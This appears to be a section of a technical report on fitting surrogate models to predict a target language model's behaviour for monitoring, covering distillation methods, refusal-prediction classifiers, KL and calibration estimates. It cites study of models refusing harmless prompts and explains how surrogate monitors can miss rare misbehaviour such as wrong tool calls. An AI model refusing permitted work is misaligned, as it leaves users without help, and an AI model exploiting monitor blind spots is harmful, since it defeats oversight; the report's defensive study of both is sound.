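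Phillips and colleagues tested the ranking on seven target models, using 1,000 held-out trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 held-out exam questions from MMLU. Each target also gave a separate, nearly deterministic answer to each question, which an 8-billion-parameter judge model marked as right or wrong. The researchers compared the student's entropy with the spread of the 32 sampled embeddings, with semantic entropy, and with two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the target's hidden state. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers that a second language model judges to imply one another. One probe was trained to predict whether an answer was correct, and the other to predict whether semantic entropy was high. The table gives each method's average AUROC for predicting a wrong answer.

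| Warning signal | Extra answers per monitored prompt | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Probe trained on correctness | none | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | none | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Spread of sampled embeddings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Student's entropy | none | 0.708 | 0.623 |

On TriviaQA, the student scores about as well as the sampled spread it learned from, but on MMLU it scores worse for six of the seven targets. The near tie on TriviaQA depends on measuring the spread in 16 dimensions. In all 128 dimensions, the sampled spread reaches 0.757, while the student, which has a harder density to learn from the same 4,000 prompts, reaches 0.703. The student's score of 0.708 in 16 dimensions also comes from choosing the best architecture for each target, and the average over all the architectures tried is about 0.66.

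An operator who has correctness labels and only wants to predict errors would do better with the probe trained on those labels, which takes no more computation to run. The student's advantages are that it needs no correctness labels and predicts a whole distribution. Phillips and colleagues also cite as an advantage that their training targets do not require checking whether answers imply one another. However, they choose which layer to read by training probes to predict semantic entropy, so their method still requires those checks at least once.

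How well the student tracks the target's spread varies widely. Phillips and colleagues measure this by the rank correlation between the student's entropy and the sampled spread over the test prompts. Averaged over 16 student architectures, the correlation was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B, with some students of Qwen3 4B close to zero. Students with higher correlations tended to predict errors better. Wider or deeper networks helped very little. Phillips and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden state of one token in one layer holds too little of the relevant information. Reading three layers instead of one raised the correlation slightly for Ministral and Llama but lowered it for Qwen3 4B, perhaps because 4,000 prompts were too few for the larger input.

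For Ministral 8B, the mean of the student's mixture was closer to the average of the 32 sampled embeddings than the target's own default answer was, with a mean squared distance of 0.008 against 0.015. The density also separates the target's answer from an answer to some other question, with an AUROC above 0.95 for most targets. It is much weaker at telling plausible answers apart. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.52 and 0.62, and its accuracy on four-option MMLU questions was 29 to 36%, where guessing gives 25%. These two tests measure correctness rather than fidelity, but the best student for Ministral used a single Gaussian, which cannot represent two separate meanings. Operators should therefore be wary of treating the integral of such a density over a region of meanings as the probability of an event.

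The student reads the target's hidden states, so the method does not work for targets available only through an ordinary commercial interface. Students also lose some accuracy outside their training data. Three students tested on the dataset they had not trained on lost about 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC on average. On MMLU, they scored between 0.57 and 0.60 after this drop, not far above the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

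### Imitating a model that returns only text

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fits a small language model, called a proxy, to target models that return only text. The proxy is a Llama 3 model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Training keeps its original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The training set contains ten answers to each of 100 prompts, half taken from general conversations and half from the dataset used in the evaluation.

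The proxy's loss has two terms:

loss = −average of log q(y_target|x) − λ × average of log D(x, y_proxy).

The first is maximum likelihood on the target's answers. The second uses a discriminator, a GPT-2 network that estimates the probability D that a given answer came from the target rather than the proxy. The proxy generates its own answers and is penalised when the discriminator assigns them a low D. The discriminator is trained alongside the proxy to tell their sources apart, with two updates for each proxy update.

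An ideal discriminator would return p/(p + q), which makes the penalty large for text that the proxy generates more often than the target does. The average covers only text that the proxy generates, so this term doesn't penalise the proxy for omitting answers that the target gives. Reverse KL behaves similarly in this respect. The likelihood term does penalise omissions, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

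Cui and colleagues track the gap between the discriminator's average confidence on the target's answers and on the proxy's. They treat a small gap as a sign that the proxy has trained enough, and in their run it settled at about 0.005. A gap this small shows only that this discriminator could no longer tell the two sets of answers apart.

To score an answer from the target, Cui and colleagues run the proxy on the prompt and answer and take its logits at each position. They keep the largest logits, set any negative ones to zero, and treat each resulting value as the amount of evidence for its token. A position counts as unreliable if the total evidence is low and spread over many tokens. The answer's score is the average over the least reliable fifth of its tokens. For each target and dataset, the table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers, first with the 3-billion-parameter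 proxy and then with the best competing method.

| Target | TruthfulQA | BioASQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.802 / 0.722 | 0.705 / 0.599 | 0.650 / 0.658 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.748 / 0.660 | 0.657 / 0.647 | 0.694 / 0.752 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 / 0.661 | 0.699 / 0.658 | 0.689 / 0.576 |

For LLaMA2-70B and Qwen3-32B, some competing methods read the target's own logits, so the proxy's results are strong for a model that sees only text, though it loses on TriviaQA for both targets. Some of the baselines may have been weak. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers at temperature 0.5, reached at most 0.658 on TriviaQA, while Phillips and colleagues obtained 0.804 with 32 answers at temperature 1, though from smaller targets.

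Very little of this performance comes from fitting the proxy to the target. On TruthfulQA, the same 3-billion-parameter model without fitting had an AUROC of 0.780 for LLaMA2-70B, 0.723 for Qwen3-32B and 0.778 for GPT-4. Distillation added 0.02 to 0.03. A small model can evidently recognise many doubtful answers without having seen the target's output. The results by proxy size also support this. For LLaMA2-70B, the AUROC was 0.777 with the 1-billion-parameter proxy, 0.802 with 3 billion and 0.780 with 8 billion. Cui and colleagues suggest that the largest proxy shares the overconfidence of large models. If so, the overconfidence that hurts its error detection could also make it a closer copy of an overconfident target.

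The fitting also does not fully determine the score. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the amount of evidence but leaves the token probabilities, and therefore both terms of the loss, unchanged. Two proxies with identical distributions could therefore give different scores. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the evidence score had a higher average AUROC over the three datasets than the entropy of the proxy's token probabilities (0.719 versus 0.670 for LLaMA2-70B, 0.700 versus 0.691 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.732 versus 0.702 for GPT-4).

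### How filtering removes the tail

Cui and colleagues select training answers with the aim of learning the high-probability regions of the target's distribution. For each prompt, they draw one answer at a temperature near zero and 14 at a temperature above 0.5. They drop sampled answers that are repetitive or too short (for example, fewer than 15 words), then keep the near-zero-temperature answer and the nine remaining answers most similar to it in meaning.

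Suppose the target does something unusual in 10% of its sampled answers, and that these answers are always the least similar to the default one. If all 14 sampled answers pass the quality checks, the filter discards the five least similar. The behaviour then reaches the training data only when at least six of the 14 answers show it, which happens for about 0.15% of prompts, and it makes up about 0.02% of the training answers. Under the same assumptions, a behaviour that appears in 30% of sampled answers makes up 3.5% of the training answers. The length rule can also remove unusual answers directly, since a refusal such as "I can't help with that" has only five words.

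A proxy fitted to these answers can match its training data perfectly and still give very low probabilities to the behaviours a monitor is meant to detect. The discriminator can't correct this, because its examples of the target's writing are the same filtered answers. Cui and colleagues prove a bound on the forward KL from the target to the frequencies in k samples, and the bound shrinks as k grows. But they acknowledge in their proof that the frequencies must be smoothed first, because raw frequencies give zero probability to any answer outside the sample, which makes the divergence infinite. The bound also doesn't cover the filtered answers, because it assumes independent draws from the target.

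Filtering the sampled answers does less harm if the surrogate only has to rank answers by reliability. An operator who wants event probabilities should sample at the live service's temperature and train on every answer.

### A surrogate for one event

If the operator knows in advance which event matters, the simplest surrogate is a classifier that reads the prompt and outputs one probability. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train one for each of 25 target models to predict whether that model will refuse a prompt. They run each target on 30,000 prompts from two public datasets, one of conversations with assistants and one of toxic and benign statements about groups of people. They identify the obvious refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot assist with that request", and use GPT-4o-mini to classify the remaining replies.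 They train DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text classifier, on 90% of the prompts and reserve the rest for validation and testing.

One answer per prompt is enough for this kind of fit. A label of 1 or 0 is a very noisy estimate of a refusal probability, but maximum likelihood fitting averages out the noise across similar prompts. Unlike the student model of Phillips and colleagues, the classifier takes the prompt's text as input, so the operator can estimate the chance of refusal without running the target or having access to its weights or hidden states.

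Errors in the labels pass into the surrogate. Pu and colleagues checked 500 replies by hand and found that 94% of the automatic refusal labels were right and that these labels covered 91% of the real refusals. Missed refusals and false alarms nearly cancel in the total, leaving about 97 labelled refusals for every 100 real ones. They do so only in a sample like theirs, where half the prompts are harmful. In traffic where refusals are rare, false alarms at the same rate among ordinary replies could outnumber the real refusals.

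Pu and colleagues use the classifier to search for harmless prompts that a target refuses. When it predicts a refusal, they find the words that contributed most to the prediction, have GPT-4o-mini write new harmless prompts containing those words, and keep the ones that the classifier again predicts the target will refuse. The resulting benchmark has 450,000 prompts. They measure refusal rates by running the targets, so errors in the classifier affect which prompts enter the benchmark but not whether a reply counts as a refusal. Because the prompts were selected as likely to cause refusals, the rates don't show how often a model refuses ordinary users. The work shows that such a surrogate can direct a search, but Pu and colleagues do not report the classifiers' accuracy or calibration, so it remains unclear whether the probabilities are good enough to replace runs of the target.

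If the operator has stored the sampled answers as text, a judge can relabel them for a new event, such as a wrong tool call, without more samples from the target.

### A surrogate with a hidden variable

A target's answers to one prompt may fall into a few broad kinds, such as refusing, answering directly and asking a question back. A surrogate can represent this with a hidden variable z that stands for the kind of answer. A router r(z|x) gives the probability of each kind, and a generator g(y|x, z) writes an answer of that kind, so that

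q(y|x) = Σ_z r(z|x) g(y|x, z).

The Gaussian mixture of Phillips and colleagues has this form, with the index of the Gaussian as z, and its ten or fewer terms are easy to add up. When z is continuous or has very many values, nobody can compute the sum exactly, and the lower bound of variational Bayes becomes useful. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, set out the bound for a language model's answers. They train a helper network s(z|x, y) that reads a finished answer and guesses its z. For every answer,

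−log q(y|x) ≤ J(x, y), where J(x, y) = E_{z∼s}[−log g(y|x, z)] + KL(s(z|x, y)||r(z|x)).

J is the ELBO with its sign reversed, so the gap is again a divergence, here between the helper's guess and the true distribution of z given the answer. Averaging over answers drawn from the target and subtracting the target's entropy gives

KL(p||q) ≤ E_{y∼p}[J(x, y)] − H(p).

The operator can therefore minimise J on sampled answers, because its average is an upper bound on the forward KL. Altabaa and Lafferty show that the right-hand side splits into two divergences. The first measures how far the generator's answers for each z differ from the target's answers that the helper assigns to that z, and the second measures how far the router's probabilities differ from the helper's frequencies for each z. For example, suppose the target refuses a prompt with probability 0.30 and the router's probability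 for refusals is 0.20, while the generator matches the target perfectly on both refusals and answers. The generator's part is zero and the router's is 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.8), or 0.028 nats. The bound is exact here because any response can be classified as a refusal or an answer from its text alone.

For monitoring, the router is attractive because it could supply the probability of each kind of answer in one pass, without generating text. This works only if z comes to represent the kinds that the operator cares about, and minimising J does not ensure that. If the generator can match the target while ignoring z, J can reach its minimum with z carrying no information. In Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments, standard training with J usually ended this way. This does not reduce the surrogate's fidelity, but it makes the router's output meaningless.

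The remedy changes the loss to give more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict, where a choice between strategies is likely to show, and in most settings less weight to the router term. The hidden variable z then tended to follow the strategy of the answer, and the same value of z often produced the same strategy on another problem of the same type. But the altered loss is no longer an upper bound on −log q(y|x), so bounding the forward KL requires computing J separately after training.

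Altabaa and Lafferty's tests also don't closely resemble monitoring. The tasks are six synthetic exercises, such as adding four numbers from left to right or in pairs. The surrogates are adapted copies of the target, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, so they save no computation. Altabaa and Lafferty measure "distributional fidelity" as the share of generated answers that are valid solutions. A model that solved every problem with the same strategy would get a perfect score, even though the target uses three.

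### Cost and resolution

Semantic Self-Distillation takes 4,000 × 32 = 128,000 generations for training. A monitor that samples 32 answers for every live prompt would generate as many after 4,000 prompts, which a busy service may receive in minutes. The 1,000 test prompts add 32,000 generations, a total the same monitor would reach after 5,000 prompts. A monitor that samples only ten answers per prompt would take 12,800 prompts to match the 128,000 training generations. The refusal classifiers of Pu and colleagues need 30,000 generations per target, and the method of Cui and colleagues needs at least 1,500. The operator has to generate new samples whenever the target changes enough to require refitting.

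Phillips and colleagues point out that developers who train models by reinforcement learning already generate many answers per prompt and could reuse them to fit the surrogate. Most of those answers come from earlier versions of the model, and the prompts may not resemble live traffic. An operator would have to draw fresh answers from the finished model for at least the test set.

For events, the number of answers per prompt also limits how precisely their probability can be estimated. An event with probability 0.01 has a 72% chance (0.99^32) of being absent from all 32 answers. Otherwise, its observed frequency is at least 1/32, more than three times the true value. The 32 answers to a single prompt therefore cannot establish that the probability is 0.01, or reliably distinguish it from 0.05, since an event with probability 0.05 is also absent from all 32 answers 19% of the time.

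The surrogate can learn such a probability only by pooling over prompts. If 100 similar prompts each have an event probability of 0.01, their 3,200 answers contain about 32 events, and the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.002. But pooling gives all 100 prompts the same estimate. If one of them has probability 0.50 and the rest only 0.005, the surrogate can predict the higher probability only if its input distinguishes that prompt from the others and the training set contains enough prompts like it.

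For a fixed number of generations, it is therefore usually better to train on more prompts with fewer answers each. The variance of the estimated average event rate is

[V + W/S]/N,

where V is the variance of the event probability between prompts and W is the average of p(1 − p) within prompts. With NS fixed at 128,000, this is smallest at S = 1. Suppose the event always happens on 1% of prompts and never on the others. With 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts, the standard error of the average rate is 0.0016, because repeated answers to the same prompt add nothing. With one answer to each of 128,000 prompts it is 0.0003. If every prompt has the same probability of 0.01, the two designs do equally well.

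Maximum likelihood can fit the surrogate with one sampled answer per prompt, whether the surrogate predicts a density over meanings or the probability of a single event. Repeated sampling is more useful on held-out prompts, where the operator needs to estimate the target's probabilities and compare them with the surrogate's.

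## Measuring how far the surrogate is from the target

After fitting the surrogate, the operator has to measure how far its distribution is from the target's. The test prompts should be new and drawn at random from live traffic. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) found with a medical language model that a surrogate fitted on benign text can match a target's fluency but not its refusals. The available measures depend on whether the target's interface returns probabilities or only text.

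### With the target's probabilities

To estimate the forward KL, the operator has the target write one reply to each of n test prompts, under the settings of the live service, and computes

d_i = log p(y_i|x_i) − log q(y_i|x_i)

for each reply. The average of the d_i is an unbiased estimate of the forward KL. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the d_i. The target only has to report the probability of text it has just written, so this works without echo access.

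In the earlier example, the target errs with probability 0.10 and the surrogate assigns error a probability of 0.01. The log-ratio is 2.30 when the target errs and −0.10 when it does not, so its mean is 0.144 nats and its standard deviation is 0.72. The standard error of the estimated mean is 0.023 nats with 1,000 outputs and 0.007 with 10,000.

An operator who can read the target's whole distribution can instead compute the exact KL at every token position and sum over the positions in each reply. The expected total is the same, but the totals usually vary less from reply to reply because the term at each position does not depend on which token the target drew there. In *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use exact per-token divergences to compare low-precision copies of a language model with the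 original. They store the original's logits for a fixed set of texts once and afterwards run only the copies. With either version, the operator should compute the standard error over prompts, not tokens, since the tokens of one reply are not independent. If the interface shows only the top k tokens, a ghost token can again stand for the hidden ones, and the result is a lower bound on the true KL by the data-processing inequality.

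The standard error is unreliable when the surrogate misses something rare. The earlier target misbehaves once in a thousand outputs, so a test of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no misbehaviour. If the surrogate puts the chance of misbehaviour at one in a million, every log-ratio in such a test is −0.001. The estimate is then slightly negative with a standard error of zero, and the operator sees no sign of the problem.

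In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare 552 models without generating text, by having them all score the same prompt-response pairs. They approximate the KL between two models as half the variance of their log-likelihood ratios across the pairs. The approximation requires both models to be close to the distribution that produced the pairs. If the pairs come from the target in the example above, a surrogate that assigns the error a probability of 0.09 has a half-variance of 0.00061, against a true KL of 0.00059. For a surrogate that assigns it 0.01, the half-variance is 0.26 and the true KL is 0.144. An operator who has the target's own outputs can get a better estimate by averaging the log-ratios instead.

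The operator can estimate total variation from the same outputs by averaging max(0, 1 − q/p). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so no single output can dominate the average, and the standard error for n outputs is at most 0.5/√n.

Operators who use the surrogate for speculative decoding can read its per-token total variation from their logs. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. The service accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). When it rejects one, it draws a replacement in such a way that the final text follows the target's distribution exactly. The expected acceptance rate at one position is

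Σ q min(1, p/q) = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − total variation,

so an acceptance rate of 85% means an average total variation of 0.15 per token. The count should leave out drafted tokens that follow a rejection, because the service discards them unchecked. The identity also fails if the service always drafts the surrogate's most likely token or accepts near matches to save time.

### With text only

If the interface returns only text, the operator can still average −log q over the target's replies. This estimates the cross-entropy, which is the target's entropy plus the forward KL. Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018) use the same quantity in *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems* to study how unpredictable word endings are in 31 languages. They fit a neural model to a language's word forms and take its loss on held-out words as an upper bound on the entropy, which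 they can tighten by fitting a better model. An operator needs the KL instead, and cannot separate it from the entropy using the loss alone.

One target might always refuse half of all prompts and answer the other half, while another refuses every prompt with probability 0.5. A surrogate that predicts a 0.5 probability of refusal for every prompt has a loss of 0.693 nats on both. It fits the second target perfectly, but its loss on the first comes entirely from predicting the wrong probabilities. If the operator collects only one answer per prompt and the surrogate cannot tell the prompts apart, the loss is the same for both targets, however many prompts the operator collects.

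For a yes/no event, a second answer to each prompt is enough to tell them apart. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 or 0 according to whether the event occurs in each answer, r the surrogate's event probability, and P the target's. Since the two answers are independent draws,

E[(r − y₁)(r − y₂)] = (r − P)².

The average of the product over prompts estimates the mean squared error of the surrogate's event probabilities. For the target that always treats a prompt the same way, the product is 0.25 on every prompt, which corresponds to an error of 0.5. For the target that refuses at random, the average is close to zero. Detecting small errors takes many prompts. With 10,000 prompts and event probabilities near one half, the standard error is about 0.0025, the same as the squared error of a surrogate that is off by 0.05 on every prompt.

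Repetition does not help with whole replies, because two replies of several hundred tokens are almost never identical. Instead, the operator can train a stronger model on the same data. The stronger model's loss is an upper bound on the target's entropy, so subtracting it from the surrogate's loss gives a lower bound on the surrogate's KL. If the surrogate's loss is 210 nats per reply and the stronger model's is 195, the surrogate's KL is at least 15 nats, apart from sampling error.

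When two models are scored on the same target, the target's entropy cancels in the difference between their losses. Subtracting losses measured on different distributions is less informative. In *Meaning to Form*, Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) estimate how much a word's meaning reveals about its sound by subtracting the loss of a model given the meaning from the loss of one without it. Each loss overstates a different entropy by an unknown amount, so they cannot tell whether the difference is too high or too low. An operator who compares a surrogate's losses on two versions of a target has the same difficulty. A rise from 195 to 200 nats may mean that the surrogate fits worse or that the new version's replies are more varied.

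Even with full access to the weights, there is no tractable formula for the probability that a diffusion language model assigns to a finished text. These models generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers instead use a noisy estimate of a lower bound on the log-probability. This makes the estimated forward KL too low on average if only the target is a diffusion model, and too high if only the surrogate is. If both are, the error can go either way.

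When the surrogate can write text, the operator can also train a discriminator, as Cui and colleagues did, to tell the target's replies from the surrogate's. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the two sources. If A is the set of replies that it attributes to the target, its balanced accuracy a satisfies

2a − 1 = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ total variation,

where P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of the target's and the surrogate's replies that fall in A. The inequality follows from the definition of total variation. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 on held-out replies therefore implies a total variation of at least 0.20. With 1,000 replies from each source, the standard error of that figure is 0.022, so a cautious operator would claim a total variation of at least 0.16.

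A discriminator gives no upper bound on the distance between the surrogate and the target. An accuracy of 0.50 may mean that the distributions match or that the classifier is too weak to find the difference. Even a perfect classifier can barely detect the omission of a rare behaviour. If the surrogate differs from the target only in never producing a behaviour that the target produces with probability 0.001, the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.5005, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 of the target's replies contain no example of the behaviour.

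### What a small distance does not guarantee

Suppose that on some prompt the target can answer directly, ask a question back, or make a wrong tool call.

| | Target | Surrogate | Contribution to forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.010 |
| Question back | 0.09 | 0.089 | 0.001 |
| Wrong tool call | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

The surrogate gives the wrong tool call a tenth of the probability the target gives it, even though the total variation between them is only 0.010 and the forward KL is only 0.014 nats.

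By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.014 nats limits the error in any event's probability to √(0.014/2), or 0.084. An operator who knew only this KL and the surrogate's estimate of 0.001 could conclude only that the target makes the wrong call with a probability between 0 and 0.085. Knowing the total variation would narrow the range to between 0 and 0.011. These bounds limit the absolute error, so they are useless for events whose probability is smaller than the bound.

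The data-processing inequality gives a tighter limit, because the KL between the two models' probabilities for the event alone cannot exceed the full KL. With a reading of 0.001, the target probability can be at most about 0.010. This is the true value in the example, so the KL cannot give a better upper limit. The limit is still ten times the reading, and the lower limit is still zero.

The KL must be very small to guarantee relative accuracy. To ensure that the target's probability is within 10% of a surrogate reading of 0.01, the KL must be below about 0.00005 nats. For a reading of one in a million, it must be below about 5 billionths of a nat. Rounding alone can exceed the second limit. Deng and colleagues store the original model's logits as 16-bit numbers, which are spaced 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16, and rounding at that spacing can add about 2.5 millionths of a nat per token. For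 a rare event, the operator therefore has to compare the two models' probabilities for that event directly.

### Accumulation over a reply

By the chain rule for KL, the token-level divergences add up to the reply-level KL, so an average of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over a 500-token reply. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation per token to 0.071, but its limit for the whole reply is 1.58, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. The reply-level KL also affects how many of the surrogate's texts an operator needs when reweighting them to represent the target.

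Much of this distance may come from harmless differences in wording, so a reply-level KL of 5 nats does not show that the surrogate is wrong about any particular event. A surrogate with a tiny average KL per token can still be wrong about an important one. Suppose the target's first token determines whether it refuses, and it refuses with probability 0.10. The surrogate gives refusal a probability of 0.001 but otherwise matches the target. The KL at the first token is 0.37 nats. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is 0.0007 nats per token, far below the average in the previous example, although the refusal rate is wrong by a factor of 100. Operators should therefore check the divergence by position as well as the average, especially at the start of replies and where a tool call begins.

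The per-token figures also apply only to the texts they were measured on. Deng and colleagues point out that their bound holds on reference text and does not guarantee how the compressed model behaves when it writes freely. When a surrogate writes its own text, an early departure from the target can lead it into contexts the test never covered.

### How close distilled students come to their teachers

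In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested distillation researchers' long-held assumption that a good student closely copies its teacher. Most later experiments on fidelity stem from this paper. They trained students only on the teacher's soft labels, then measured the average forward KL and top-1 agreement on held-out data. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models have the same most likely class, so it ignores most of the distribution. If a teacher gives two classes 0.90 and 0.10 and the student gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models agree on the top class, although the KL is 0.35 nats.

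Agreement also needs a baseline, because accurate models agree even when neither has copied the other. If one model is right on 95% of inputs and another on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a control student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher.

On an easy task, distillation produced a near-perfect copy. The teacher was a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images, and a student with the same architecture, given enough unlabelled images, agreed with it on over 99% of the test set. On harder tasks, students fell well short of that agreement, even when they had the same architecture as the teacher. Some teachers in the table are ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

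| Task | Teacher | Agreement | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | one network | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | five networks | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | one network | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | five networks | 88.4% | 0.142 |
| Small images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | one network | 77.2% | 0.836 |

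In CIFAR-100 experiments with larger networks, the control students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from student and teacher both being good at the task. On ImageNet, the student of a single network was slightly more accurate than its teacher (75.3% against 74.8%), so it was not a perfect copy.

When student and teacher have the same design, a lack of capacity cannot explain the gap, because the student would match the teacher exactly if it had the same weights. More varied training images helped only a little. The best method raised agreement with a five-network teacher from 84.5% to 86%. Stanton and colleagues trace most of the gap to optimisation. On CIFAR-100, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started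 the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training settled on a poor fit when the teacher's share was 0.25 or less, but agreement was close to 100% from 0.375 upwards, which shows that a good solution existed and ordinary training did not reach it.

An operator cannot use that remedy, because a small surrogate has no set of weights that corresponds to the target's. But the experiment is a reason to measure the KL on both the training and test prompts. If it is low on the training prompts and high on the test ones, the surrogate needs more data. If it is high on both, more data alone is unlikely to help. The surrogate may be too small or lack part of the target's input, or the training may have stopped at a poor solution.

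Later work partly restores the link between fidelity and performance. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on 2% to 100% of the teacher's training data and compared each with a student trained on the true labels of the same examples. Distillation helped most when data were scarce. On CIFAR-100, it added 25 percentage points of accuracy with a tenth of the data and only 2 points with all of it. The students whose accuracy improved most over label training also gained most in agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion, arguing that most of the benefit accompanies closer agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%.

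This is weaker evidence than it seems that accuracy indicates fidelity. With more data, the label-trained student becomes more accurate and so agrees more often with an accurate teacher, which shrinks distillation's advantage in both accuracy and agreement. The results also differ between images and text. Distilled image classifiers developed internal representations more like their teacher's than label-trained students did, but distilled language models often developed representations less like their teacher's than label-trained ones did.

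*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested Qwen and LLaMA students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 reasoning and instruction tasks. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen model's average mathematics score by about 10 points and the largest student's by 0.2. The correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was negative on all six mathematics tasks, and significantly so on two. The overlap between the student's and teacher's written reasoning was not significantly related to performance on any of the six.

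These results show that accuracy and imitation are separate in language models too, but not how far the students' distributions were from the teachers'. In this study, "agreement" means that the final answers match, and "fidelity" means BLEU, a machine-translation score for shared word sequences. When answers are sampled, even a perfect copy would not score perfectly on either measure. A model that gives two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 agrees with an independent run of itself 58% of the time, and two runs that reach the same answer may share little wording. An operator who can only compare sampled answers should therefore run the target twice on the same prompts and use its agreement with itself as the baseline.

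## Measuring and repairing calibration

A surrogate can be calibrated to the target model's behavior without being calibrated to correctness. Whether an operator can safely take a reading of 0.30 at face value therefore depends on whether it is meant to predict the target's behavior or an answer's correctness.

### Copying an overconfident target

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a badly overconfident teacher. On the multiple-choice algebra questions of the AQuA-RAT dataset, the teacher gave its preferred option an average probability of 74.5%, but that option was correct only 44.7% of the time. A small model that copied the teacher perfectly would have the same two figures. Its 74.5% would accurately predict how often the teacher picks that option when sampled at temperature 1, but would overstate how often the option is correct by about 30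 percentage points.

A student trained on the teacher's probabilities had an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. It picked up much of the teacher's overconfidence but was not a close copy, since its average confidence was far lower. The researchers trained another student on the output of a probe that read the teacher's hidden states. The probe's confidence (52%) was close to its accuracy (50.3%), and so was its student's (35.5% against 29.4%). This second student is better for judging whether an answer is right but less useful for predicting what the teacher will answer, because its training labels no longer follow the teacher's own probabilities.

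An audit should also run the target with the live service's settings, because they affect the result. Busbridge and colleagues tested students with 198 million parameters that had learned from their teachers' full distributions. The students were well calibrated against the token that actually came next in the text, as were their teachers, whose calibration errors were between 0.4% and 0.6%. But the same students looked underconfident when measured against the teacher's most likely token. If a teacher gives its top token a probability of 0.6, a perfect student does too, but this comparison counts that token as correct every time. Auditing the target at temperature zero creates the same problem. A target that refuses a prompt with probability 0.3 may never refuse it at temperature zero, so a correct reading of 0.3 would look like a false alarm.

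### Calibration without fidelity

Calibration to the target is a much weaker property than fidelity. The earlier surrogate gives 0.255 to two equally common prompts whose true refusal probabilities are 0.01 and 0.50. It is wrong about both prompts but still perfectly calibrated, because 0.255 is the average of the two probabilities.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the reading r and the outcome y (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), does register this failure. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split it into three parts. In this report's notation,

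E[(r − y)²] = E[(r − c)²] + E[(c − P)²] + E[P(1 − P)],

where P is the target's event probability for a prompt and c is the average of P over all prompts with the same reading. The reliability term, E[(r − c)²], measures miscalibration. The grouping term, E[(c − P)²], measures how much the target's probabilities vary among prompts that the surrogate treats alike. The irreducible term, E[P(1 − P)], comes from the target's own randomness, and even a perfect surrogate cannot lower it. Many papers combine the grouping and irreducible terms under the name "refinement", as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) explains, and this hides the part that an operator could reduce with a better surrogate.

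The table gives the three terms for four surrogates on the same two prompts. The readings of 0.091 come from the surrogate fitted with reverse KL.

| Readings for the two prompts | Reliability | Grouping | Irreducible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.162 |
| 0.255 and 0.255 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.190 |
| 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.217 |

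The surrogate with readings of 0.05 and 0.25 is miscalibrated, but it has a better Brier score than the calibrated surrogate that reads 0.255 in both cases. It is also easier to repair, because the operator only has to replace 0.05 with 0.01 and 0.25 with 0.50.

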